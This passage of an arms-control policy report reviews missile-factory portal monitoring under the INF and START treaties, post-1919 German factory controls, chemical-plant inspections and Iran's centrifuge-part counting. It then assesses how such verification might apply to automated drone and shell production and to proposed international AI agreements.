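2. Before a large shipment reached the gate, the plant declared whether it held a missile or stage at least as big and heavy as a banned one.
3. Inspectors could weigh and measure any vehicle. Those too small or too light to hold a banned missile could go.
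4. If a vehicle was big enough but the plant had declared no missile, inspectors could look inside. The plant then had to show that any large container was harmless.
5. If the plant had declared a missile, inspectors could measure its canister and take an image of the contents. Eight times a year they could have a canister opened and measure the stages inside.

Even eight openings were a substantial check. If a plant shipped 50 missiles in a year and five were illegal, inspectors who opened eight at random would have about a 60 percent chance of finding at least one of the five. The plant would not know in advance which eight they would open.

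At Votkinsk, Americans patrolled the fence in pairs and staffed the gate in shifts of four, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, part of the official history. Sensors in the ground set off an alarm when a vehicle left, and an infrared device compared its outline with an SS-20's. Most of the team worked for Hughes, an American company with a five-year contract worth up to $24.1 million (Los Angeles Times' *25 Technicians ‘Willing to Sacrifice’ Will Go to the Soviet Union*). Five military officers supervised them and dealt with the plant.

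The Soviet inspectors at Magna used simpler tools. According to the history on the Federation of American Scientists site, about 400 to 500 vehicles passed through the plant's gates each week, and the inspectors checked large loads with a tape measure and a fixed rod. At first they looked for anything longer than 3.68 meters and wider than 1.02 meters, the size of the Pershing II's first stage.

### The X-ray dispute of March 1990

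The Americans did not think tape measures were adequate at Votkinsk, because the stage they needed to measure was inside a missile that was itself inside a canister. They built CargoScan, an X-ray machine that cost about $40 million including development. A cable would pull each missile railcar through the machine, and the image would show the length and diameter of the second stage. The Soviets worried that it would also reveal secrets about the SS-25, which the treaty did not restrict.

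The machine was not ready until January 1990, a year and a half after the inspectors arrived. A former inspector recalled in The Moscow Times (2015) that opponents of the treaty in Washington, such as Senator Jesse Helms, used the delay as evidence that nobody could verify compliance.

According to the official history on the Federation of American Scientists site, Soviet officials objected in late February to the storage of the tapes, the operating rules and the X-ray safety procedures. On March 1 a railcar left the plant with a missile, and the Soviets refused to let the Americans scan it. Both sides agreed to park it in a building in the American compound while their governments talked. On March 9 plant officials announced that the railcar was leaving. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, declared a denial of treaty rights, had photographs taken and asked the Soviets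 to open the canister, which they did. Two more missile railcars left without a scan later that day.

Secretary of State James Baker protested to Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze. Experts from both governments spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without weakening the scan. The machine was in use by the end of March.

The dispute stayed manageable partly because the inspectors could still measure the railcars and look inside the disputed canister while the diplomats argued about the X-rays. The two countries also wanted the treaty to last, and they were negotiating a larger one. A government that wanted to cheat could have raised the same safety objections and kept them going for months.

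### Costs and results

Hosting inspectors cost the United States more than sending them. The government reportedly spent about $100 million securing communications around Magna so that Soviet inspectors could not listen in on unrelated work. Running costs were lower than expected. The Government Accountability Office later used actual spending to estimate them at $12.4 million a year for both sites, in 1989 dollars. GAO's *Arms Control* (1991) points out that this figure is too low, because agencies did not always track treaty costs separately and left out the salaries of full-time military staff.

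No public record shows a banned missile leaving either gate. This could mean that both sides complied honestly, that cheating took place at other sites, or that the inspectors deterred it. Neither side had much reason to cheat at the end of the Cold War, so the inspections may mainly have given both governments confidence in a bargain they already wanted to keep.

The INF Treaty ended in August 2019 over a weapon that inspectors at the Votkinsk gate would probably have missed. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of producing and testing a banned ground-launched cruise missile, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Russia denied it. Gate monitoring under the treaty had stopped in 2001, and the plant it covered made ballistic missiles. Five years of public accusations did not change Russia's behavior.

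### Counting missiles under START

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, took effect in December 1994 and gave the inspectors at Votkinsk a second task. It limited long-range missiles but did not ban them all, so the Americans needed to know how many mobile missiles Russia had built. Arms Control Wonk's *Votkinsk Portal Monitoring Facility* (2009) describes the monitoring as a guard against a secret build-up of these hard-to-find missiles.

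The treaty did not allow X-ray imaging. Monitors measured and looked at each canister and recorded a unique identifier inscribed on the missile, according to *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet from DTRA, the Pentagon agency that ran the site. An inspector who later visited a missile base could match a missile there with one that had left the factory. A missile without a recorded identifier would have been evidence of secret production.

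Russia built only dozens of missiles during the 15 years of START monitoring, so the inspectors could examine each one. START also covered a plant at Pavlograd in Ukraine, where monitoring lasted five months. The treaty gave Russia the right to monitor a plant at Promontory, Utah, that assembled the American Peacekeeper missile, but that right lapsed in April 2001, after the United States had stopped making the missile. INF monitoring ended a month later, after 13 years, and the Russian inspectors left Magna. From then on, only the United States had inspectors at the other country's missile factory.

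### Why the inspectors left in 2009

Russia resented this. *"Bulava" Was Left Unsupervised* (2009), a Russian commentary translated by Watching America, complained that American inspectors could record a new missile's serial number at the gate and, within a day, announce a visit to check whether its unit had put it into service. Meanwhile, it said, Russia's inspectors in Utah had been asked to leave.

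START was due to expire on December 5, 2009, and Russia insisted that the replacement treaty leave out the monitoring of missile plants (RIA Novosti's *Russia opposes monitoring of missile plants under new deal with U.S* (2009)). According to AFP's *US, Russia uphold 'spirit' of expiring nuclear pact* (2009), the United States pushed for an extension and Moscow refused. The last 20 inspectors left on December 4.

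Officials from the Bush and Obama administrations blamed each other. The Washington Times (2009) reported that the Bush administration's November 2008 proposal to Russia did not include Votkinsk. Paula DeSutter, who had been in charge of verification, said the administration did not want to limit missiles and so had no need to count them. Obama's team did want to limit missiles, but told Congress that it "got stuck" with the earlier deal. DeSutter replied that it was only a proposal and that Obama's negotiators could have asked for more.

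Both accounts can be partly right. Moscow wanted the inspectors out, and the 2008 proposal made it harder for Washington to insist that they stay. Monitoring might have been easier to preserve if Russian inspectors had still been watching a working American plant.

### What New START kept, and what is left

The replacement treaty, New START, took effect in February 2011, after 14 months without inspections. It kept data exchanges and visits to bases, and it improved warhead checks by letting inspectors count the warheads actually on a chosen missile, whereas START had assigned a fixed number to each type. Each side also had to give notice within 48 hours when a treaty-limited missile left a factory, but no inspectors were stationed at the gate, as NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* explains. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification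 in Arms Control* (2011) attributes the changes partly to a wish to reduce cost and complexity.

The reliability of a notice depends on the government that sends it, though inspectors at a base might later find an unreported missile. Those inspections stopped when Russia refused them, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty.

New START expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) describes a reported handshake understanding between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months. Trump turned down Putin's offer to keep observing the treaty's central limits, and by December there were still no negotiations (Arms Control Association, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, 2026). On November 19 Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their statement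 contained no steps toward limits. However, Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it joins arms control (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). For now, each government has to estimate the others' missile production from satellites and other intelligence.

### Would it work for shells and drones?

Gate monitoring worked at Votkinsk because there were few plants to watch, the missiles were large, the treaties banned them or allowed only a modest number, and each side could monitor the other for most of the period. Shells and drones meet some of these conditions better than one might expect.

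By 2009 Russia was building all its intercontinental missiles at Votkinsk. Inspectors could also cover Russia's two main long-range drone plants and the four plants that were meant to make the US Army's shell bodies. But Ukraine's small drones come from hundreds of workshops, which can move to another basement before inspectors arrive. Stationing 30 inspectors at each of 300 sites would take 9,000 people.

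Product size matters less for shells than it did for nuclear missiles. A filled 155 mm shell weighs about 47 kilograms, so the 36,000 rounds the US Army received in March 2026 would fill about 85 trucks with 20-tonne loads. Magna's inspectors handled far more traffic than that every week. Inspectors at a shell factory could weigh the trucks and open a few at random. An error of 1 percent would be only 360 shells, too few to change a war, whereas one hidden SS-20 could destroy a city.

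Random checks also work in large factories. If a tenth of a drone plant's output were of a forbidden type, eight random openings would give inspectors about a 57 percent chance of finding one, almost the same as in the missile example, and 29 openings would give them a 95 percent chance. If only 1 percent were forbidden, they would need about 300 openings for the same 95 percent chance.

Agreeing on a limit is the harder problem. The INF Treaty set the limit at zero, so a single SS-20 would have proved a violation. Countries are unlikely to ban artillery shells, and a country at war will not accept a cap on them. In peacetime, two rivals might agree on a yearly maximum, but each would also want to know how many shells the other already had.

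Faster production leaves less time to respond to a violation. At Votkinsk, a violation would have built up missile by missile. Alabuga reportedly makes more than 5,500 drones a month, so a government that took a month to respond to an excess would face that many more. Inspectors who may not enter a plant also can't see what it has stored. A plant like Alabuga that stored three months of output could ship more than 16,000 drones in a few nights. A drone treaty would therefore need to let inspectors into the warehouses or limit how much a plant could store.

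Access would be difficult for Russia and Ukraine, which are at war, and awkward for the United States and China. The United States and China could each open a few plants, but the same number would cover a much smaller share of Chinese industry because China has far more factories. Companies would also resist, as Repkon did when the Americans wanted to see its other customers' shell lines. The experience at Magna suggests that a host can protect its secrets, but at a high price.

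### When the product is a matter of software

The check at Votkinsk depended on a physical difference that the Soviets could not easily remove. A plant that can switch products by changing its software would undermine this kind of check.

A permitted drone and a forbidden one might have the same frame, motor and battery, so they would look identical in an X-ray at the factory gate. The difference could be a program loaded after the drone leaves, or a warhead that soldiers attach near the front.

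The design could also change faster than the rules. After the INF Treaty took effect, the two governments needed 18 months to agree on detailed procedures for gates that handled a handful of known missiles. Russia changed the antenna on its Geran drones in about eight months, and Anduril wants its plants to change products much faster than that. Inspectors working from a list of forbidden dimensions would often have to ask diplomats for a new one.

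Gate monitoring also can't show what a plant could make next month. Plants can switch products, as the tableware maker did when it converted to bazooka parts. Inspectors would learn of a switch only when the first weapons reached the gate. That would still give some warning, probably days or weeks, which is more than a rival without inspectors would get.

Inspectors might do better to watch parts that software cannot replace. Every shell needs explosive, and every long-range drone needs an engine and a warhead. Fewer plants make these than assemble the weapons, and a treaty could let inspectors count them at those plants' gates, much as inspectors track materials and machines at chemical plants and centrifuge workshops. The jet engines for Russia's newer drones all come from China, so inspectors would learn more by counting there than at a Russian assembly hall, if Beijing allowed it.

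Automation could also help the inspectors, because a software-run plant records every unit, part and work order. A government could fake those records, but they would have to match the weight of every truck at the gate, the deliveries of explosive and what inspectors found when they opened crates at random. The Soviet Union gave the Americans a declaration for each large shipment and let them check it with a scale, a measuring device and an X-ray. A plant's production log could serve as a much fuller declaration, as long as inspectors could still choose which crates to open.

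## Limits on weapons capacity in civilian industry

Governments have sometimes tried to control the capacity to make weapons as well as the weapons themselves. After the First World War the Allies decided which German factories could make arms. Since 1997 the Chemical Weapons Convention has opened thousands of ordinary chemical plants to inspection, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran let inspectors track the parts for its uranium centrifuges.

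### German factories after 1919

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines, military aircraft and poison gas. It allowed Germany to make arms only in factories the Allies had approved, and gave it three months to close every other place that made, stored or designed them. Germany also had to give up any special arms-making equipment that its small army did not need.

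The Inter-Allied Military Control Commission began enforcing these rules in January 1920. At its height it had nearly 400 officers. They could go anywhere in Germany, but German liaison officers went with them and few visits came as a surprise. The commission oversaw the destruction of more than 33,000 guns and barrels and about 38 million shells. At Krupp's works in Essen, workers broke up some 9,300 machines.

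Machine tools caused the most difficulty. A lathe built to bore gun barrels was easy to condemn, but an ordinary lathe could make parts for either a howitzer or a tractor. The commission generally had the specialized machines destroyed and let firms keep the ordinary ones or scatter them among other plants. Krupp switched to locomotives, farm machinery and cash registers, and kept many of its weapons engineers.

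German firms moved forbidden work to countries where the commission had no authority. Krupp took a large stake in the Swedish arms maker Bofors, and the work of Krupp engineers there led to the 88 mm anti-aircraft gun of the Second World War. In 1922 German shipyards set up a submarine design office in The Hague, with secret help from the navy. The office designed submarines for Turkey, Spain and Finland, and the Finnish design became the model for Germany's first new submarines.

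The Soviet Union, which had not signed the treaty, helped Germany evade it for its own reasons. The aircraft maker Junkers built planes near Moscow, the German army trained pilots at Lipetsk and tank crews at Kazan, and Soviet factories made artillery shells for Germany. The *Manchester Guardian* made this public in December 1926, weeks before the commission left Germany. Inspections inside Germany had largely stopped when France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr in January 1923, and did not fully resume until September 1924.

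The limits still kept the number of weapons down. When Hitler took power in 1933, Germany had no tank force and only the beginnings of a secret air force, and rearming took years of heavy spending. But its engineers had kept their skills, and its shipyards had begun to collect submarine parts. In June 1935 Britain agreed that Germany could have submarines again, and the first one entered service 11 days later.

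By then the problem was enforcement, not detection. Hitler had publicly announced an air force and conscription that March, and neither Britain nor France was willing to use force to stop him.

### Inspecting civilian chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 member states, bans chemical weapons and sorts the chemicals that could go into them into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains the weapons themselves, such as nerve agents, and each country may hold no more than a tonne of these for purposes such as medicine and research. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which ink makers use and which can be turned into mustard gas in one step. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, a First World War gas now used to make plastics.

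Ordinary organic chemicals are not on any list, but the plants that make them could be converted to make weapons. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) explains that inspectors can visit a site if it makes more than 200 tonnes of them a year. The threshold falls to 30 tonnes for chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, elements found in nerve agents and mustard gas.

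Each government collects declarations from its companies and passes them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Inspectors then choose sites and check whether each plant matches its declaration. The figures below come from the OPCW's report for 2024 (OPCW 2025); the last column is the number of sites divided by the number of visits.

| Type of site | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Average wait at that rate |
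|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 years |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 37 years |
| Other organic chemicals | 4,441 | 137 | 32 years |

Schedule 3 and ordinary plants are chosen for inspection partly at random, and those already inspected are less likely to be chosen again. A company therefore can't rule out an inspection in any given year, but most won't have one for decades.

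The rules protect trade secrets. Inspectors give an ordinary plant five days' notice and normally stay no more than 24 hours. Managers may cover sensitive equipment and restrict access if they show in some other way that the plant is complying with the treaty. Inspectors took samples for analysis at only six of the 200 industrial sites they visited in 2024. Companies have accepted this arrangement for nearly three decades, which is a considerable achievement, but five days is enough time to remove evidence of small-scale weapons production.

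None of the 200 inspections in 2024 left inspectors uncertain about compliance, but they asked for better information after 108 of them. Three plants turned out not to qualify for inspection because of errors in their declarations. International trade records were worse, with mismatches between the two countries' figures for 567 of the 807 declared transfers above the reporting threshold. Most of these mismatches are probably bookkeeping errors, but a real diversion would be hard to distinguish from them.

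Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industrial inspections a year, but in 2021 it carried out only 80. The OPCW (2025) has approved 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027. India (2025) objected to the lower figure for 2026 and argued that 241 was the normal level and should not count as an increase.

The world's largest inspection system for civilian industry exempts plants that make only explosives, so it leaves out the chemicals that matter most to a shell factory.

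Inspectors mostly check what governments have declared, so undeclared programs are the system's greatest weakness. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and later amended its first declaration 20 times, adding a production plant and several research sites that it had left out. By the end of 2024, inspectors had resolved only seven of 26 questions about the declaration. The government that took power that December has let inspectors in, but the OPCW (2026) reports that when a team went to examine 75 undeclared cylinders near Aleppo in January 2026, it learned that someone had removed them a month earlier, reportedly to a scrapyard.

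A treaty member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection of any site in that country. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that none has ever taken place. Governments may not want to reveal the intelligence behind an accusation, or may worry that a search will find nothing.

### Counting centrifuge parts in Iran

A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas inside a thin tube called a rotor. Rotors are among the hardest parts to make because they must withstand enormous speeds. Some designs join several tubes with flexible rings called bellows. A secret enrichment plant would need thousands of these parts, so the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran covered the workshops that made them as well as the plants that used them.

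The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) sets out limits on Iran's uranium enrichment. For ten years Iran could enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 of its oldest type of centrifuge, the IR-1, and for 15 years it could keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. It had to draw replacement IR-1s from storage and could not make new ones until its spares fell to 500. After eight years it could start making up to 200 a year of each of two newer types, but without rotors for the first two years.

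For 20 years Iran was also to declare its rotors and bellows and the main machines for making them. These included flow-forming machines, the type that cracked the steel for artillery shells at Mesquite, and machines that wind carbon fiber into tubes. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked how many rotor tubes the workshops made, whether the designs were permitted and where the tubes went.

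The counts supported one another because a secret plant would have needed secret supplies of both rotors and uranium, and inspectors were watching both. American officials estimated that the deal lengthened Iran's breakout time (here, the time needed to produce enough uranium for one bomb) from two or three months to about a year. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) puts the cost of this monitoring and related inspections at €10.4 million a year.

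The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. Iran began abandoning its limits a year later, and on 23 February 2021 it ended the extra inspections it had accepted under the deal. Some cameras kept running at first, with Iran keeping the recordings, but in June 2022 Iran had the equipment removed. The IAEA concluded that it had lost track of Iran's centrifuges, rotors and bellows, and that "it will not be possible to restore" its knowledge of them.

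Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment halls, and in late May 2025 they were counting the groups of centrifuges at Natanz and Fordow, but they did not know how many other centrifuges Iran had built. If, hypothetically, Iran's workshops could make 100 rotors a month, they could have made 5,100 unseen by inspectors in the 51 months from February 2021 to May 2025, minus any that inspectors later found installed. That is about as many centrifuges as the 2015 nuclear deal allowed Iran to use for enrichment.

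Missing a year would do much less damage to chemical inspections than to a running count of parts. An inspector who returns to a chemical plant can still see what it makes now, but a running count depends on an unbroken record, and after a gap inspectors can rebuild it only if the country shows them everything it has.

On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran that day and the inspection did not take place. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still did not know in November 2026 exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran told the agency that month that talks on monitoring could not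 go ahead under the threat of attack.

### A tenfold rise between inspections

An automated drone plant could change its output much faster than a uranium program can. Suppose a treaty lets a plant make 2,000 long-range drones a month, and inspectors visit every three months. The day after they leave, the plant raises its output to 20,000 a month. By the next visit, it has made 60,000 drones, 54,000 more than the treaty allowed. Russia launched about 54,000 Shahed-type drones, including decoys, in 2025.

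In general:

excess = (actual output − permitted output) × (time to detect + time to respond)

The table uses the same plant and assumes that governments need a month after detection to agree on a response.

| How often inspectors check | Extra drones when they notice | Extra drones a month later |
|---|---|---|
| Every three months | 54,000 | 72,000 |
| Every month | 18,000 | 36,000 |
| Every week | About 4,200 | About 22,200 |
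| Every day | 600 | 18,600 |

Going from quarterly to weekly checks makes a large difference, but daily checks add little more, because with weekly checks most of the excess already builds up while governments argue over how to respond. A treaty that paid for daily monitoring but left the response to open-ended talks would waste much of the money.

Surprise visits would have limited value. If inspectors came at random times, four times a year on average, they would have about a 28 percent chance of arriving in the first month of cheating. The plant could not plan around the visits, but a government willing to risk being caught would usually get its first 18,000 extra drones.

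Limiting the machines would do more. A plant designed to make 2,000 drones a month on a single eight-hour shift, five days a week, could make at most about 8,400 by running nonstop. To make 20,000, it would need production lines beyond those required for its lawful output. If inspectors had made sure that no such lines existed, the excess after three months would be 19,200 drones instead of 54,000. If 50,000 extra drones were enough to matter in a war, the breakout time would rise from less than three months to nearly eight, and a quarterly visit would come well before the plant could make that many.

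A limit on stocks of parts would be stricter still. If the plant could keep only 2,000 engines, it would use them up in three days at the higher rate and then depend on deliveries. The cap on Iran's uranium stockpile worked similarly.

All of this assumes that inspectors know about the plant. The calculation would leave out a second, undeclared plant.

### What inspectors could count

Inspectors could try to measure automated arms production at several points, from the machines that go into a plant to the weapons that leave it. Measuring earlier gives more warning, but more of what inspectors would find also has civilian uses.

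| What they count | Who could notice a breach | How soon | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished weapons | Inspectors at the gate | Within days at a watched plant | Unwatched workshops, warheads fitted elsewhere |
| Explosives and rocket motors | Inspectors at the few plants that make them | Days with meters on the line, up to a year with annual declarations | Old stocks and imports |
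| Machine tools | Makers and exporting governments | At the sale, often months before production | Resale through other countries, homemade machines |
| Robots | Makers, from sales and service records | Weeks to months | Moving robots from civilian plants |
| Electricity | Grid operators | Hours to days | Civilian work in the same building |
| Software | Inspectors with access to the plant's computers | Minutes with live records, perhaps never without | False records, secret copies |

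Counting finished weapons gives the clearest proof of a breach but the least warning. It works best for large weapons that armies keep for years, and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited tanks and artillery this way. It works less well for drones, which are small enough to store in shipping containers and which an army at war uses up within weeks.

Explosives look more promising, at least for the larger drones. If each drone in the example carried 50 kilograms, the extra 18,000 a month would need 900 tonnes of explosive. Rheinmetall planned to make 1,900 tonnes a year at its new German site, so the cheating plant would use that much in little more than two months. Chemical inspectors already check plants that make 200 tonnes a year of far less dangerous substances. For small frontline drones with 1.5 kilograms of explosive each, the extra demand would be 27 tonnes a month,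 or one and a half truckloads, which inspectors could easily miss.

Civilian use of explosives is a manageable problem. Mines and quarries use enormous quantities, but mostly cheap mixtures based on ammonium nitrate, whereas armies prefer TNT and RDX. Stocks are a bigger problem, because a country that had filled its depots before the treaty took effect could go for months without making more. Counting rocket motors would work well for missiles, which already depend on a handful of motor makers, but most drones don't need them.

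Tracking machine tools would give earlier warning. The makers know who bought each machine, and some Japanese firms fit sensors that lock a machine if its owner moves it. Governments already control exports of the most precise ones. But machine tools last for decades, and any country with a large engineering industry has a great many of them. The Allied officers in Essen could recognize a lathe for gun barrels, but a modern computer-controlled machine is harder to identify as a weapons tool because it can cut a pump housing and a missile part on the same day.

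Robots are even less specialized, and there are too many to track individually. China installed 354,000 in 2025, so a weapons plant with 500 would account for about 0.14 percent of that year's installations. A national robot count could show that a country was becoming able to mobilize quickly, but not that it had begun mobilizing.

Electricity use can be measured quickly, but it is a poor indicator of drone assembly. If each drone took 50 kilowatt-hours to put together, the extra 18,000 a month would draw about 1.2 megawatts. A large car plant can use tens of megawatts, so the increase would not be noticeable on its meter. Electricity use would be a better indicator of growth in aluminum smelting and other heavy industries that have to expand before arms production can.

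Software records would show a change in production first, since a plant has to load new instructions before it can make a new product, but they would also be the easiest evidence to fake. A company could keep a second set of files, so inspectors would have to confirm that the records came from the machines actually in use. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that treaty inspectors have relied on physical measurements that independent experts can check, and that AI systems offer nothing comparable. That objection is strongest against a treaty on how a plant's AI may behave. Production records are easier to test because inspectors can compare them with the goods entering and leaving the plant.

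Combining several counts would make cheating harder than relying on any one of them. A plant hiding a tenfold rise in output would have to find explosives and engines outside the monitored supply, hide spare lines from inspectors and falsify its records to match. The Iran nuclear deal took the same approach, covering both uranium and centrifuge rotors.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Most recent proposals would count computer chips instead of arms or machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that advanced chips resemble nuclear material because both have civilian and military uses, are expensive to produce, come from a concentrated supply chain and are easy to count. Drone parts share some of these features, since China dominates the supply of magnets and jet engines for drones, but frames, batteries and small motors come from too many places to control in the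 same way.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a treaty under which countries would gather their AI chips in declared sites, where inspectors could monitor the chips' use or confirm that they were switched off. This resembles the Versailles list of approved factories. It could work for chips already in large data centers, but a government could not gather robots this way because they have to be wherever goods are made.

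Fujimoto and Benz would limit computing power only in military AI, not in civilian companies. They present the link between computing power and military risk as a hypothesis that still needs testing. The link is probably weak for arms plants, because scheduling a drone production line takes little computing power compared with training a large model.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also borrows from the chemical treaty, proposing records from the chips, usage logs from cloud companies, audits of data centers and challenge inspections. It credits the chemical inspectorate with making covert weapons programs difficult to hide. That seems too generous, given Syria's record and the fact that no challenge inspection has ever taken place under the treaty.

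*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) comes closest to addressing automated arms production. It suggests that countries monitor the production and distribution of robots and their components, using private financial data and occasional inspections, to get early warning of automation. It rates this as highly feasible within one or two years, partly because enough robots to transform an economy would be hard to hide. It also suggests inspecting military plants for new and especially powerful weapons, which it rates as highly feasible within two to four years, though it predicts that secrecy and a lack of political will would be large obstacles.

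Those ratings seem right about the technology but optimistic about the politics. None of these proposals limits drones or shells, and counting robots without limiting arms would give governments cause for worry but no agreed response. Still, early warning has some value without a limit, because it could show a government that a rival neighbor's factories had not changed since last year.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also describes ways to protect secrets. A trusted AI system could read a company's confidential records and report only whether they showed a violation. Or a company could hand over encrypted records and reveal selected parts later. For example, a drone plant might submit an encrypted production log every evening, and each quarter inspectors might ask it to reveal the logs from three days they choose. The plant could not change a log after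 submitting it, but it could still submit a false one.

Companies may refuse anyway. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the American drug industry lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. The treaty still has no formal verification system. The Soviet Union signed it but ran a huge germ weapons program, partly under the cover of a civilian drug organization. Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to be even harder to verify than biology, because software is intangible, changes quickly and often looks the same in civilian and military use.

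Military secrecy is a more serious objection for arms plants than for drug companies. An enemy could use a list of drone factories, with their output and stocks, to choose targets. Ukraine could hardly give such a list to an international body with Russian members. Countries at peace might have the same fear after the bombing of Iran, which began the day after Iran declared a new plant, although no public evidence shows that the declaration led to the attack. Inspectors can promise to keep locations confidential. Satellites already find most large plants, so a treaty that covered only those would reveal less than one that covered every workshop.

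The burden on civilian industry depends on where governments set the threshold. The chemical treaty exempts small producers and requires little more than a yearly form from most of the others. A similar rule for automated industry might cover only plants that could make, say, 1,000 long-range drones a month on their existing lines. It would be hard to decide which car and appliance factories met that test, since one engineer could honestly estimate that a plant needed two weeks to convert and another that it needed six months.
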